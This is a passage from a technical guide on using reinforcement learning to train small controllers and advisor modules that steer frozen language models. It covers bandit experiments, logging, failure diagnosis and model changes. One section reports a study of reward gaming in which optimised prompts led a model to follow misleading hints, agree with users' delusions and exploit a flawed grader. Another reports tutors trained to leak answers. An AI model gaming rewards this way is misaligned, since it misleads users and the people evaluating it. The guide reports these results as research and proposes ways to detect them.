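Paul then gave both controllers 300 attempts at tool use with Haiku, in two runs each. They still succeeded only 61% to 65% of the time. Over successive windows of 50 attempts, the bandit's success rate went from 62% to 68% and REINFORCE's from 60% to 74%, though neither rose steadily. REINFORCE may have been improving slowly, but with so few attempts per window, the rise could be chance.

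Paul blames the number of combinations, since 60 attempts can cover at most 8% of them. That is plausible, but the way the controllers represented the combinations probably made learning much harder. A third of the combinations turn the tools off, which makes the database jobs impossible. If random choice fails every time it turns the tools off, its score of 0.64 with Haiku means that it succeeded in about 96% of its other attempts, the same as the static prompt. So the controllers mainly needed to learn to leave the tools on. But they kept a separate estimate or score for each combination, so a failure with one combination without tools didn't affect the values for the other 242. A controller with one value for each of the 18 options would have tried "never", the option that turns the tools off, about 20 times in 60 attempts, which is plenty to reject it.

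The bandit's initial estimates were also a handicap. They were all above the highest reward Paul had observed, to encourage it to try new actions. A bandit that starts this way tends to choose combinations it hasn't tried, and after 300 attempts more than half of the 729 would still be untried. This would explain why its score hardly changed.

The static prompt included optimised worked examples that the controllers couldn't choose, which may have given it an advantage besides its settings. Running the same fixed settings without those examples would show how much they contributed.

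The study is therefore good evidence against learning from scratch over hundreds of unrelated combinations, but weak evidence against learning settings in general. Paul recommends starting with an optimised static prompt and adding a learned controller later. Paul also proposes, but didn't run, an experiment with a controller that starts from the static prompt's settings, which would be a sensible next step.

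### Log each part, then scale up

A single reward can't show which part of the system failed, so for every rollout the software should save the original input, the module's output, the exact prompt sent to the frozen model, that model's raw reply, the action or answer extracted from that reply, and each component of the reward. It should also save the model's version and the number of tokens.

With these logs, a developer can measure each part separately. Suppose the household robot's description of a spill is adequate 95% of the time, the candidates then include a good action 90% of the time, the chooser picks it 80% of the time, and the robot carries it out successfully 90% of the time. The whole system succeeds about 62% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90). Even a perfect chooser would raise this only to about 77%, so any further improvement would have to come from the other parts.

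The logs can be wrong. Paul's software reused stored replies to repeated prompts, and these replies had no token count. The first analysis counted them as zero tokens, which understated the static prompt's token use because that prompt repeated the same context so often. Paul corrected this by estimating the missing counts from the length of the text.

A trial run can use ten examples and a cheap task model. With 20 epochs and groups of eight, it takes 1,600 calls. The reward should rise clearly, even if the module is only memorising the examples. If it doesn't, the developer should look for a fault before adding data. Once the reward does rise, the next run can use perhaps 50 examples and a separate test set to check whether the module has learned anything general.

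### Common failures

The last column of this table separates failures and remedies that researchers have reported from advice that rests on reasoning alone.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts in a group get the same reward | The example is too easy or too hard | Count such groups | Filter the examples, give partial credit or enlarge the groups | Reported |
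| The learner keeps repeating a useless action from the start | All initial values are equal, and the software picks the first action on the list | Shuffle the list and see whether the choice changes | Break ties at random and force some exploration | Failure and remedy reported, test reasoned |
| Many rewards are missing, or the run crashes | Malformed output | Count format errors for each part | Score them as failures and keep the run going | Reported |
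| Adding an untrained module lowers the score | Bad advice replaces good answers | Run the frozen model alone | Let the frozen model answer first, then train the module to comment | Reported |
| The score rises, but the frozen model contributes little | The module does the task itself | Score the module's output directly | Penalise complete answers, or drop the frozen model | Failure and penalty reported, the rest reasoned |
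| The reward rises while quality falls | The reward checker has a flaw | Use a measure that training never used, and read the prompts | Fix the checker or edit the prompts | Reported |
| Performance changes although the module hasn't | The provider has changed the task model | Rerun a fixed set of inputs | Return to the old version, retrain or remove the module | Effects of deliberate swaps reported, the rest reasoned |

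### Groups with no difference in reward

When the reward is 0 or 1 and the system succeeds with probability p, all G rollouts in a group agree with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes. With groups of eight, this is under 1% if p is 0.5, but 43% if p is 0.9 and 92% if p is 0.99. Doubling the group size lowers the middle figure to 19%, at twice the cost per example.

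The software can discard the uniform groups after running them, but that doesn't save any calls. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead estimates each example's difficulty in advance and runs only those of intermediate difficulty. This is especially useful when every rollout calls an expensive frozen model. Singhal and colleagues' prompt-sensitivity filter serves the same purpose.

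Rewards within a group may vary entirely because of the frozen model's randomness, so variation alone doesn't show that the module has something to learn. To check, the developer can run the frozen model eight times with the same piece of advice and compare the spread of rewards with the spread for eight different pieces of advice. If the spreads are about equal, the module has little to learn from, and it needs more varied advice or rewards averaged over several answers.

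### Ties and malformed output

In an early test of Paul's bandit, all the values started at zero, and the software broke ties by choosing the first combination on the list, which happened to turn the tools off. After five attempts at tool use, the success rate was 0%. The bandit explored at random only 10% of the time, so it had a 59% chance of not exploring at all in five attempts. Paul fixed this with random tie-breaking and the high initial values. For a long list of actions, random tie-breaking is safer than high initial values, which can keep the learner exploring for hundreds of attempts.

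On some programming tasks, Claude Sonnet used up its token limit on reasoning before it wrote the code. The malformed output caused an error that stopped the whole job, including 39 other attempts. Paul changed the software to give such an attempt a reward of 0 and continue. In the affected jobs, 2.5% to 7.5% of attempts then failed this way.

It helps to treat the two models' errors separately. Singhal and colleagues penalise a malformed prompt without running the task model, which saves ten calls. A malformed reply from the task model can count as an ordinary failure, because a better prompt might prevent it. If a network error occurs, the software should repeat the call and count the error against neither model.

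### A module that does the task itself

In the first version of their paper, Asawa and colleagues found that trained advisors often solved the mathematics or tax problem in full, and the frozen task model repeated the solution or edited it lightly. For Kalamang, the advisor wrote several complete translations and the task model picked from them. They call this *over-advising* and say it isn't always a fault, since the task model can still handle unrelated requests. But if the small advisor already solves the problem, the developer may be paying to run a large task model that mostly repeats the answer.

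The clearest measurements come from tutoring. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter tutor for a frozen "student" model with 8 billion parameters. The reward was the student's success rate after the conversation, minus a penalty λ if any judge rejected the tutor's behaviour, for example for giving away the answer. A separate judge from another model family measured the leaks on 500 test problems:

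| Tutor | Conversations that gave away the solution | Student's improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3% | 11.3 |
| Trained without a penalty | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 |
| Trained with λ = 1 | 18.4% | 24.7 |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 |

Without a penalty, training tripled the share of conversations that gave away the solution. The penalty largely fixed this while keeping more than half of the student's improvement. But this share didn't fall steadily as the penalty's weight, λ, rose, so a developer has to test several values.

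A tutor can also give away an answer without stating it, by leaving only a sum such as 2 + 3 for the student. The reward in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) includes a fixed penalty for any conversation in which the tutor states the solution or makes the remaining work trivial, however much the student improved.

### A reward that training can exploit

Biddulph and Carroll studied reward gaming by building three tasks with deliberate flaws and using GEPA to write prompts for a 30-billion-parameter model. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following it. In the second, the model got a higher reward for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. In the third, the model had to build a chain of words and list the weaknesses of its own answer, but the grader read that list and gave the chain a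 lower score because of it.

Optimising the prompts generally raised the flawed reward and lowered a second score that measured what the researchers wanted. Prompts that caused frequent gaming of the reward usually described the trick in plain language. When another language model deleted those instructions, the second score rose and gaming became less common.

These results don't show how often gaming happens naturally. In most runs, Biddulph and Carroll told the prompt-writing model to look for such tricks, because it otherwise tended not to suggest them. They also told the editing model which trick to remove, but a developer may not know this.

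Even with a readable static prompt, this check can miss bad behaviour that the frozen model shows without any instruction. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt, so the optimised prompts did not need to mention self-criticism. A chooser produces no text, so the developer needs a separate measure of quality.

### A changed task model

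Several experiments have moved optimised prompts from one model to another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy was on average 1.4 points lower than with each model's ordinary prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which used chess puzzles, 31 of 49 transfers between models helped, 16 hurt and two made no difference.

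Learned vectors can also remain partly useful after a change of model, if they fit the new one. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), vectors trained for one vision-language model helped a newer version on 13 of 20 object-detection datasets and hurt it on the other seven. They transferred better than a written description of the same vectors on 18 of the 20, so text isn't always the more portable format, at least between related models.

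A developer can detect an unannounced change in the task model by running the same 200 inputs every week, with and without the module. If the success rate is around 80%, a drop of 8 points between two weeks is about two standard errors, and comparing the results input by input can reveal smaller changes. If both scores fall, the task model has probably become worse at the task. If only the score with the module falls, the module no longer suits the model, and the developer can switch it off while retraining it.
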